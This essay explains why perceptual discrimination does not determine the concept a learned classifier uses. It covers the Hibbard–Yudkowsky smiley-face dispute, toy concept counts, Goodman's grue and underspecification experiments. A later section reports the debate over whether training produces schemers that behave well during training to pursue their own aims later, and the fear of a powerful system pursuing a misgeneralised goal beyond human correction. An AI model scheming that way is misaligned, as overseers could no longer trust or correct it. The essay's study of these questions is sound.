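# Why perceptual discrimination ability does not fix which concept a learned system classifies by

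## What is the difference between telling things apart and classifying them?

A system discriminates between two inputs when it responds differently to them, either in its output or internally. It classifies inputs when it assigns them to categories, treating different inputs as the same for some purpose. For example, a person reading handwriting can see that one seven has a bar through its stem and another does not, yet read both as sevens. The ability to see the bar does not determine whether the reader uses it to classify the mark.

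The difference matters most for systems that learn their categories from examples. In supervised learning, people label a set of examples, called the training data ("smile" or "not a smile"), and run a procedure that adjusts a program until its answers match the labels. The resulting program follows a rule that determines whether each possible input belongs to the category. This rule is the learned concept, and the concept the labelers had in mind is the intended concept. The two may agree on every training example and still disagree on inputs that nobody thought to include.

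In June 2006, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of a smile to argue over whether a system intelligent enough to tell real cases from fakes would also classify them correctly.

### The smiling-face dispute

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to make sure that machines far more intelligent than people would be good for people. He distrusted laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine might look for loopholes. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving the machines values instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and human unhappiness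 discouraged it. Hibbard warned against reducing the values to a single number such as average happiness, since that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would go wrong at the recognition step. In a May 2003 email, quoted in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard 2003), he objected that vast numbers of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a criterion of this kind. Three years later he circulated a draft book chapter that used smiley faces instead of mannequins, in a passage quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique of such arguments. He asked whether a neural network (a program made of many simple units, whose connections are adjusted by training) that had learned to distinguish smiling human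 faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. If so, a machine with that network as its values, and with enough power, might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) made three complaints about Yudkowsky's draft in the first of several emails titled *Re: Two draft papers*. He said that Yudkowsky had attributed to him the failings of a type of network he had never proposed to use, and was attacking an idea he had since replaced. The third complaint, which is the one people remember, was that anyone able to build a super-intelligence could also build recognition better than a person's, so Yudkowsky should not have assumed that it would fail at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". Hibbard's public statement, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), argues that the scenario contradicts itself because it needs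 a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky denied the charge's assumption that the scenario depended on the machine failing to notice something. On 6 June 2006 he replied that AI researchers tend to measure stupidity by distance from their own goals. Counting a smiley as a smile looks foolish compared with what the programmers wanted, but a network that learns from labels has only the labels to go on. On 12 June 2006 he granted Hibbard's premise that a super-intelligence can, of course, discriminate between a molecular smiley and a smiling human. He added that an ordinary neural network can too, and that it can also discriminate between two pictures of the same smiling person from slightly different angles. In the weakest sense, discriminating only means checking whether two strings of ones and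 zeros are equal.

A machine that can tell things apart could still classify them in different ways. The designers want the two pictures of one person in the same class, and the person and the smiley in separate classes. The machine can find a difference in each pair, but that difference does not show which pair belongs together. Yudkowsky remarked that no picture has a little tag inside it marking it as a good example.

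### Two small datasets

His message described a toy case. The training data contain three smiles, labelled plus, and twelve other things, labelled minus (six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car). The machine later becomes a super-intelligence and encounters eighteen new items. These include two new human smiles, more dogs, cats and boats, and kinds of things that were not in the training data, namely galaxies, nanofactories and three smileys. One way to sort the new items puts only the two human smiles in the plus class, while another also includes the smileys. Both are consistent with all fifteen training labels.

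*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a second version that replaces the dogs with frowning faces. When the minus examples are animals and vehicles, the concept "any human face" fits the labels just as well as "a smiling human face", and a machine that learned it would count frowns as plus. Including frowns among the minus examples rules that concept out, but it doesn't settle whether smileys count as plus, as a comparison of two surviving concepts shows.

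| Kind of item | Label in the training data | Under "a smiling human face" | Under "anything smile-shaped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smile | plus | plus | plus |
| Human frown | minus | minus | minus |
| Cat, boat, car | minus | minus | minus |
| Galaxy, nanofactory | none | minus | minus |
| Molecular smiley face | none | minus | plus |

The two concepts disagree only in the last row, which has no label. Which one the machine adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit its training data. The correct concept depends on what people want the category for. *Magical Categories* gives the example of someone classifying artworks, who might find it obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Someone counting happy people in the room would leave her out.

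In this case, designers could rule out "anything smile-shaped" by adding a few smileys to the training data and labeling them minus. But Yudkowsky worried that correction would come too late. A young, weak machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, he argued, people's frowns count for little against an enormous number of smileys. He also thought designers could not list all such cases beforehand, because far too many concepts fit any realistic set of labels.

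### Hibbard's argument from consensus

Hibbard's last and best reply, which did not rely on the contradiction, was that he had by then given up hard-wired recognition. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (Hibbard, 2004) had replaced it with two learning processes that run side by side. One keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the humans it currently recognises. The other learns how to behave in the world, and its reward is human happiness as the first process identifies it. Hibbard argued that a fixed recogniser would not keep up as the world changes, especially under the influence of intelligent machines.

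Hibbard's reply of 15 June 2006 built on this design. He argued that people constantly rely on agreement about categories, and that they agree well enough to understand one another. Some cases are ambiguous, but almost everyone would say that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He concluded that a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will learn to classify as they do, at least where people agree with one another. Hibbard had originally written of a machine that recognises human emotions as accurately as any person, but he accepted Yudkowsky's suggested wording, "classify in the same way humans do".

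This is a much stronger argument, because it includes a source for the information that the toy datasets lack. The machine now gets the boundary right because people keep showing it where the boundary is, not merely because it sees well. This also answers part of the worry about timing, provided that people can still give corrections.

Hibbard combined this with a weaker argument. He reasoned that reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties) is enough for intelligence in humans and will be enough in machines, so a super-intelligent machine will classify within the range of human consensus. This does not follow, because on his own account reinforcement learning is a way of posing problems so general that it includes genetic evolution and the scientific method. Something that broad can hardly determine which categories a particular learner ends up with.

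The narrower claim, about a learner rewarded for agreement, is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then need a concept of people agreeing with it, which raises the same difficulty. Whatever concept it learned might also include tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Whether it would depends on how actual learners generalise, and neither man pointed to an experiment that could decide it.

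### The tank detector

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* tells a story in which the US Army wants a neural network that can detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers collect 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on 50 of each kind until it classifies them all correctly. The network may have memorised those photographs, so the researchers test it on the other 100, and it classifies every one correctly. They give it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

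The story illustrates most of the terms used in research on this subject. A feature, or cue, is a property of the input that a classifier can use, such as the outline of a tank or the brightness of the sky. The outline is a core feature, because it belongs to the intended concept. The sky is a shortcut feature, because it only correlates with that concept in the training data. The hundred photographs that the researchers kept back are a held-out test, made up of examples drawn in the same way as the training data but not used in training. Such a test detects memorising, but this one could not detect reliance on the weather, because weather and tanks lined up as neatly in the second hundred photographs as in the first. The Pentagon's pictures then introduced a distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of input seen in training and those seen later.

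In his email of 12 June, Yudkowsky also reversed the story, so that the researchers want to separate sunny days from cloudy ones. They use the same photographs and labels with a slightly different algorithm, and the network learns to detect tanks instead. Nobody would conclude from this result that the network was unable to register clouds.

This parable is almost certainly untrue, though Yudkowsky wrote that it "might or might not be fact". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that gathers printed versions going back to 1992, finds that they contradict one another about nearly everything, including the decade, the army, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or an accident in developing the film. None leads back to a primary source. The story probably began with an audience question at a talk in Los Angeles in the early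 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting to a speaker, who had described a network that detected tanks, that it had only learned to separate bright pictures from dim ones, but nobody seems to have established that he was right.

The same essay argues that a modern image network would be unlikely to make this particular mistake. Engineers now routinely brighten, darken and recolour their training pictures, and they usually start from a network already trained on more than a million images from a thousand categories. The tank story is therefore a clear illustration, but it provides no evidence that networks rely on shortcut features. That evidence has to come from controlled experiments.

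### The relation in symbols

A vending machine that takes coins is simple enough to show how discrimination and classification fit together. It measures the diameter and weight of each coin and then applies a rule that accepts or rejects it. Write x for the coin, r(x) for the pair of measurements and g for the rule. The machine's verdict is

f(x) = g(r(x)).

In a neural network, r(x) is the representation, meaning the internal activity that the network computes from an input x. The decision rule g turns this activity into an answer. The system's concept is the function f over every possible input.

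Suppose that a foreign coin x′ has exactly the same diameter and weight as a local coin x. Then r(x) = r(x′), so f(x) = f(x′) for any g. The owner cannot make the machine accept one coin and reject the other by adjusting the rule. To separate them, the machine would need another measurement, such as the metal's conductivity.

Suppose instead that the foreign coin is slightly lighter, so that r(x) ≠ r(x′). The rule may now reject the foreign coin, but it may also accept both, perhaps because the owner set a wide range of weights so that worn local coins would pass. If all customers pay with local coins, testing the rule on the day's takings won't show whether it accepts foreign ones. The owner will find out after a distribution shift, such as moving the machine to an airport where some customers try foreign coins.

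More generally, a representation r divides all possible inputs into groups whose members share the same value of r. A classifier built on r can give different groups different labels, but it must give every member of a group the same label. A finer representation has smaller groups, so it allows more concepts. Discrimination ability therefore limits which concepts the system can classify by, but does not determine which one it uses. If r(x) = x, the system can discriminate between any two different inputs and could classify by any concept.

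The formula implies that if a system classifies two inputs differently, its representation must separate them. But an observer can't tell from a shared classification whether the representation separates the two inputs.

Hibbard's contradiction disappears once the representation r is separated from the decision rule g. Controlling a galaxy would require a very fine representation of the world, but the smiley-face scenario requires only a decision rule that puts two of that representation's values in the same class. In the 2001 design, the two abilities would even have developed separately, since simple machines were to learn the classifier and the more intelligent machine was to receive it ready-made. The intelligent machine could have an excellent model of what people mean by a smile, use it to predict what they will do, and still take its rewards from the older classifier. Hibbard expected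 that classifier to exceed human accuracy, but measured accuracy is agreement with the labels on labelled cases, and molecular smileys had no labels.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a more careful version of Hibbard's view in a comment on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a poor idea. But he argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a super-intelligent machine would not turn the world into happy faces through failing to tell smiling faces from happy people. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. He allowed that it might still do so if happy faces were its goal. In terms of the formula, Legg gave a reason to expect a good r but conceded that g could still be wrong.

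Yudkowsky answered that no single deep abstraction goes with any given example. An apple, for instance, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Legg's comment. If a learner's representation is organised around people and their happiness, the learner might find the intended rule more easily than a rule about curved lines. The right kind of discrimination would then at least make the learner more likely to classify by the intended rule. How much more likely is an empirical question, and experimenters have since found networks that represent the intended distinction internally but classify by a different one.

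## Why do fine discrimination and labelled examples still leave the concept open?

In Yudkowsky's toy datasets, at least two concepts fit every label. In a small enough world, one can count all the concepts that fit.

### Thirty-two concepts from three labels

A hypothetical learner registers whether a thing has an upturned mouth, whether it is a living human face, and whether it is larger than a millimetre. These three yes/no attributes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of thing, and the learner can tell any two kinds apart. Its training data contain human smiles labelled "yes", and human frowns, cats and boats labelled "no". Cats and boats count as the same kind here, since neither is a human face or has an upturned mouth.

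| Upturned mouth | Living human face | Larger than a millimetre | Example | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | human smile | yes |
| no | yes | yes | human frown | no |
| no | no | yes | cat, boat | no |
| yes | no | yes | large painted smile | none |
| yes | no | no | molecular smiley | none |
| no | no | no | speck of dust | none |
| yes | yes | no | microscopic living smile | none |
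| no | yes | no | microscopic living frown | none |

A concept assigns yes or no to each of the eight rows. The labels fix three of these values, and each of the other five can be yes or no, so 2^5 = 32 concepts agree with every label. One is the intended concept. Another is "anything with an upturned mouth", and another includes only human smiles and specks of dust. Half of the 32 include the molecular smiley as a smile.

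A designer who thinks of the molecular smiley can label it "no", which leaves 16 concepts. Eight of those still include a large painted smile. If the designer labels that "no" too, the remaining eight differ only on specks of dust and living faces too small to exist, so in this world a careful designer can nearly determine the concept by labelling examples by hand.

That stops being true as the world grows. With n yes/no attributes there are 2^n kinds of thing, and 2^(2^n) ways of answering yes or no for all of them. If the training labels cover k kinds, the number of concepts that fit is

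2^(2^n − k).

Labelling one more kind halves the number of candidate concepts, but adding an attribute doubles the number of kinds and so squares the number of candidate concepts there are before any labelling.

If the learner can also detect whether a thing is in sunlight, it can distinguish 16 kinds of thing. If the training data show each of the three labelled kinds in both sun and shade, the labels cover six kinds and leave ten open, so 2^10 = 1,024 concepts fit. If all the training photos were taken in sunlight, the labels cover only three kinds and leave 13 open, so 2^13 = 8,192 concepts fit, including one that counts human smiles only in sunlight. In both cases, the original 32 concepts still fit, as the ones that ignore sunlight. Finer discrimination has added candidates without ruling any out, so something other than discrimination and the labels has to exclude more of them.

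*Magical Categories* does the same calculation for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Labelling a million images would subtract only a million from the exponent 2^65,536. The figure overstates the practical difficulty, since almost all of these images look like static, and how a smile detector classifies static hardly matters. Still, there are far too many images that do look like something to label them all.

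### What the learner has to add

Suppose a learner favours none of the 32 concepts over the others. Sixteen of them include the painted smile and 16 exclude it. After someone labels the molecular smiley, 16 concepts remain, of which eight include the painted smile and eight exclude it. However many labels the learner gets, it can classify only the kinds it already has labels for.

Favouring some concepts does not help either if all 32 are equally likely to be the intended one. Whatever concept the learner picks, it will on average classify two and a half of the five unlabelled kinds correctly, the same as by tossing a coin for each. In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved general results of this sort, now called no-free-lunch theorems. They show that no learning method does better than any other on cases outside its training data when performance is averaged over all possible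 target concepts with equal weight.

The equal weighting is the weak point in applying no-free-lunch results to actual learning, because people do not choose their categories at random. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) objected to a similar assumption about the set of all possible computer programs, arguing that if that set had no structure, nobody could write useful programs. No-free-lunch results therefore do not make learning hopeless, but they do imply that a method succeeds on unseen cases because its preferences happen to suit the categories it is applied to.

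Those preferences are its inductive bias, and the simplest kind excludes most concepts from consideration. Yudkowsky's essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) borrows an example from a textbook by Tom Mitchell, in which a learner must determine which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind have two values each. That makes 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts. Mitchell's learner considers only rules that, for each attribute, either require a particular value or ignore it, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and the wind". There are 109 of these, counting the rule that rejects every day.

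With so few rules, a small number of examples can eliminate most of them. A fifth attribute, the temperature of the water, raises the number of rules to 325, and nine examples could narrow these to one if each eliminated half of those left. With forty yes/no attributes there are more than a trillion kinds of day, yet about 64 such examples would be enough. But the restriction on rules also prevents the learner from representing "sunny or warm", so no amount of data will teach it that concept if that is what the tennis player has in mind.

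The same restriction transforms the smile example. Only four rules of this form fit the three training labels:

- an upturned mouth;
- an upturned mouth on a living human face;
- an upturned mouth on something larger than a millimetre;
- an upturned mouth on a living human face larger than a millimetre.

The bias has cut 32 candidate rules to four without any extra labels. If the designer labels the molecular smiley and the painted smile "no", two rules remain. They disagree only about living faces too small to exist, so this learner would end up with the intended concept for practical purposes.

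*Superexponential conceptspace*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, points out that a bias can also take the form of probabilities. The learner then rules out no concept but starts by treating some as more likely than others. A natural choice is to favour short rules. In the smile example, though, the shortest of the four rules is "an upturned mouth", which accepts the molecular smiley and the painted smile. A learner that prefers the shortest rule that fits the examples would therefore misclassify both until somebody corrected it, even though its bias is a sensible one.

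### Grue, quus and the frog

Which rule is shortest depends on the attributes the learner starts with. If "smiling living person" were a single basic attribute, the intended rule would be as short as any. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) presents a puzzle based on this dependence. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims give different predictions for emeralds dug up after t.

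Grue's definition mentions a time only because it is written in terms of green and blue, so the mention of a time does not show that grue is an artificial concept. Goodman made this point by defining "bleen" the other way round, as blue if observed before t and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", and would think green was the contrived one. A preference for simple concepts therefore cannot select one without a language in which to measure simplicity, and the examples do not supply that language.

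Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a record of successful use in past predictions, such as "green", over words without one, such as "grue". He called this record entrenchment. Many philosophers think it depends too much on historical accident to be the basis of inductive logic. It seems more plausible as a description of what a learner needs. If a good bias comes from a history of use, a system trained on a great deal of human writing presumably inherits some of that history, while one trained on fifteen labelled pictures does not.

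Goodman assumed that people know what they mean by "green". Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, published in 1982, puts even that in doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes a sceptic confronting someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57 and who now says that 68 + 57 is 125. The sceptic says the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both functions. The sceptic asks what fact makes it true that the person meant plus. The answer may cite any fact about the person's mind or behaviour, and the sceptic does not question anyone's memory or arithmetic.

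For a learned classifier, this moves the difficulty to the people who wrote the labels. They may never have thought about molecular smileys, so it is not obvious that their concept of a smile already covered them. *Magical Categories* gives the more serious example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, however carefully labelled, could not teach a machine whether switching off that life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case had no influence on the labels. Yudkowsky thinks people settle such cases by new moral argument, and if he is right, there was no finished concept for the labels to convey.

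The obvious reply to Kripke's sceptic is that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke objected that people have no dispositions for numbers too large to think about, and that they are disposed to make mistakes. The reply works much better for a trained network, because its concept, the function f(x), is nothing more than its dispositions to answer. We can find out how it classifies a molecular smiley by showing it one. But its dispositions cannot provide the standard for whether that answer is right. Kripke's Wittgenstein looks for the standard in the agreement of a community, much as Hibbard did, and a community has not yet agreed about a case it has never considered.

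A third puzzle, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, concerns what makes something a mistake. If someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse", most people would call this an error. But if horses and cows on dark nights both regularly cause that thought, why does it mean "horse", which makes it sometimes wrong, rather than "horse or cow on a dark night", which would make it always right? The same question applies to a network that labels a molecular smiley "smile". It might be misapplying the intended concept or correctly applying a broader one, and a list of its inputs and outputs fits both descriptions.

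Fodor later turned the problem against the theory of natural selection, in a passage that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes. Frogs snap at flies, and the small black dots in the air around them are quite often flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches just as many flies as one that aims at flies. Fodor argued that selection therefore cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied that there is no precise inner target for selection to get right, because what inner states are about is always somewhat fuzzy. Belrose and Pope agree, and conclude that evolution and machine training have an easier task than Fodor supposed, because they need only produce systems that behave properly in the situations those systems are likely to encounter.

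Rosenberg may well be right about the frog's inner target, but there is still a definite answer to how the frog behaves when a pellet flies past. One commenter on the essay pointed to human birth rates, which have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Whatever evolution instilled in people led them to have plenty of children in ancestral conditions, but it no longer does in those countries. Behaving properly in likely situations is very useful as long as the likely situations stay the same.

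### What the count predicts

Many concepts fit the labels, and 31 of the 32 concepts in the smile example are not exactly the intended one. Belrose and Pope argue against inferring from such a count that a learner will probably end up with a wrong concept. They are responding to a report by the AI researcher Joe Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue its own aims later. One argument Carlsmith discusses is that training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals would lead a system to scheme than would lead it to behave well sincerely.

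One reply is that counting the functions that fit the examples leads to a false prediction about ordinary learning. Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 different functions agree with all 992 training answers. The share of these functions that would get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Anyone who gave every function the same chance would therefore have wrongly expected the network to fail on new problems.

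Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for doing badly on examples outside its training data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and close to guessing on anything new. Ordinary training did not find these networks, though many of them lay near the one it did find, which got 98.5% of the new examples right.

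Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule has a well-known problem: its results depend on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if the chord is chosen by picking two random points on the circumference, 1/2 by picking a random point along a radius, and 1/4 by picking a random midpoint inside the circle. The smile example has the same problem, since the chance of picking a concept that agrees with people about everything that exists is 1/8 when choosing at random among the 32 concepts, but 1/2 when choosing among the four short rules.

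Carlsmith defends counting as a reasonable guide for someone who knows nothing else. If Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it would be strange to feel sure that he did not eat Chinese food. That seems fair, but it means that further information very easily overrides the count. Anyone who learns that Bob loves Mexican food should stop relying on the number of restaurants, and researchers do know something about what networks tend to learn.

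The other reply is that Belrose and Pope counted functions when they should have counted programs. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the example of data points that lie along a line. A program could learn the line, or it could memorise each point and do anything elsewhere. Only one function is the line, while endlessly many others fit the points, so counting functions seems to favour memorising. But a great many programs compute the line, because one can take the shortest such program and add comments or useless code to it. A short rule leaves more room for this padding than a long list of memorised points does, so counting programs favours the line.

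This stops the counting argument from making the false prediction about addition, but turns it into an argument about simplicity. One of the essay's authors doubted that such reasoning about idealised computers carries over to neural networks, and Hubinger said he had no airtight argument that deception was likely in them. Even if it does, it favours whichever concept has the shortest program, and nobody has shown that this concept is usually harmful.

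The dispute does not undermine the claim that inductive bias, not discrimination, selects the concept. Belrose and Pope's evidence supports it. The 992 sums were consistent with rules other than addition, and the sabotaged networks fitted their training data about as well as the good one did. Something about ordinary training must have favoured the solutions that generalise. The ability to tell the problems apart would not have favoured them, since a network also needs that ability to memorise.

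The further claim that the selection will probably go wrong needs evidence about networks' actual biases. Belrose and Pope think the evidence points the other way, because networks would not be worth money unless they were strongly biased towards generalising as people want. One commenter called this misleading, arguing that the biases have nothing to do with what people want, but that engineers have become fairly good at predicting them. When a model generalises badly, engineers guess what was missing from the data, collect more varied examples and train it again. If this is right, commercial success shows that people can steer the bias where they notice the failures. It is weaker evidence about molecular smileys, which by Yudkowsky's account would appear only after people had lost the power to correct anything.

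Some of Yudkowsky's pessimism now looks mistaken. *Magical Categories* mocks the idea of getting a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games, yet Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a neural network to evaluate positions. Chess is an easier case because its rules determine who won any finished game and so supply a label for whatever new play the learner produces, while no such rules exist for smiles. Critics also point out that a present-day language model answers no when asked whether filling the world with molecular smileys would be a good way to make people smile. Here the learner's bias, together with an enormous amount of human text, has led it to classify an unfamiliar case as people do.

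Defenders of the essay answer that a system trained to produce replies people rate highly would give this reply anyway. They are right that one cannot tell from the reply what else the system would do, especially in a design like Hibbard's first one, where a separate classifier supplies the rewards. But the reply is evidence against any claim that the intended boundary is too complicated to learn.

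Langosco and colleagues (2023), in a small experiment raised by a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and did not go after the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes corrected this. The experiment partly supports both sides. The agent learned none of the astronomically many peculiar rules that would also have fitted the training set with some coins moved, but when no coins were moved, it learned the wrong one of two simple rules.

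## Does the same training always produce the same concept?

Even with the same inductive bias, repeated training can select different concepts from the many that fit the labels, because chance plays a part in training a neural network. The connections start at random strengths, and the examples usually arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, and engineers normally choose it without much thought. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce networks that have almost the same held-out score but classify unfamiliar inputs differently.

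### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out examples. These predictors all have close to the lowest achievable average error on new examples drawn in the same way as the training data. A held-out test only estimates this error, so it cannot distinguish between them, and the procedure returns one arbitrarily. The arbitrary choice does no harm if the predictors all behave alike in use.

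F* is far smaller than the set of all functions that fit the training labels. It excludes functions that do badly on held-out data, such as those that reproduce 992 sums but fail on new ones. Underspecification is therefore a problem even for someone who rejects the counting arguments.

In a standard epidemic model, for example, infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.35 and D = 20. Both settings fit the early case counts, but the first implies that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second implies about 58%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early cases, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

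Sometimes the training data favor the wrong feature, which is a different problem. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so a network that ignored them would score worse on held-out photographs. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In the tank story, by contrast, tanks and clouds predicted the labels equally well, so a network that detected tanks would have scored just as well as one that detected clouds.

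The two problems need different remedies. If using the wrong feature raises a model's held-out score, someone has to change the data or accept a lower score. If different features give equally good scores, an added constraint may not lower the score. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the inputs of a network that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients. Its held-out performance stayed the same, although networks trained with that input had relied on it to varying degrees.

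### Fifty networks and a thousand genetic scores

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same kind of model several times, confirming that the held-out scores were nearly equal, and then running "stress tests" on inputs chosen to reveal differences. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their seeds. The stress tests included ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings, and distorted versions of the ImageNet test pictures. They also tested 30 copies of a larger network, Big Transfer. These copies all started from one network already trained on 300 million images and differed only in their final training on ImageNet.

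| Test pictures | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | Big Transfer: mean accuracy | Big Transfer: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

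The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on the originals. A copy's accuracy on the originals was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones. The larger network was much more accurate throughout, but its copies still differed, especially when the contrast changed.

Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Part of that increase is expected, since networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers. Stronger evidence of real differences is that some copies were consistently more accurate than others. If errors had fallen at random among the copies, a spread in accuracy as large as the one on ObjectNet would have occurred about 0.2% of the time. For the ImageNet spread, the figure was 20%, which is quite consistent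 with chance.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) used a much larger experiment to reach a similar conclusion about ordinary test scores. He trained 60,000 networks with different seeds on a standard set of small pictures and split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, so choosing the run with the best held-out score would gain almost nothing. However, Jordan found real differences between runs when the test pictures came from a different distribution than the training pictures.

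The medical experiments matter more in practice, though some are small. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between networks on these photographs than on the standard test, and the smaller sample (287 photographs against 3,712) did not readily explain the difference. Two of the networks gave probabilities of disease that were similarly reliable for the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

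In another case they built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting the pressure inside a person's eye. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can represent a whole cluster, and each score used a different set of representatives. All the scores did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their accuracy varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, where 1 would mean the scores ranked in the same order in both groups and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. The variation came from a choice of inputs that specialists normally make by rule of thumb, not from random seeds.

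### What the variation proves

These experiments show that a held-out score does not determine which rule a model follows, but they don't show that any of the rules is a concept a person would recognise. A network that classifies pixelated pictures more accurately than another need not have a better concept of a dog. It may just be less sensitive to some fine texture, and the difference between the two networks may have no short description.

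In simpler tasks, researchers can state the rival rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. One rule labels a string positive if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another does so if its brackets nest properly. Both rules fitted every training label. The networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same sort. The researchers then tested them on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but did not nest properly.

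| String | Kind | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Starts with an opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | yes | yes | yes |
| `(()` | training | no | no | yes |
| `)(` | new | yes | no | no |
| `())(` | new | yes | no | yes |

Many networks followed one of the two expected rules on the new strings. A small third group answered according to the first bracket, even though that rule misclassifies half of the negative training strings. Those networks had evidently learned a more accurate way to classify the training strings but used the cruder rule on new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the cruder rule was left over from an early stage of training. So a model's behaviour on new inputs need not follow any simple rule that describes its behaviour on the old ones.

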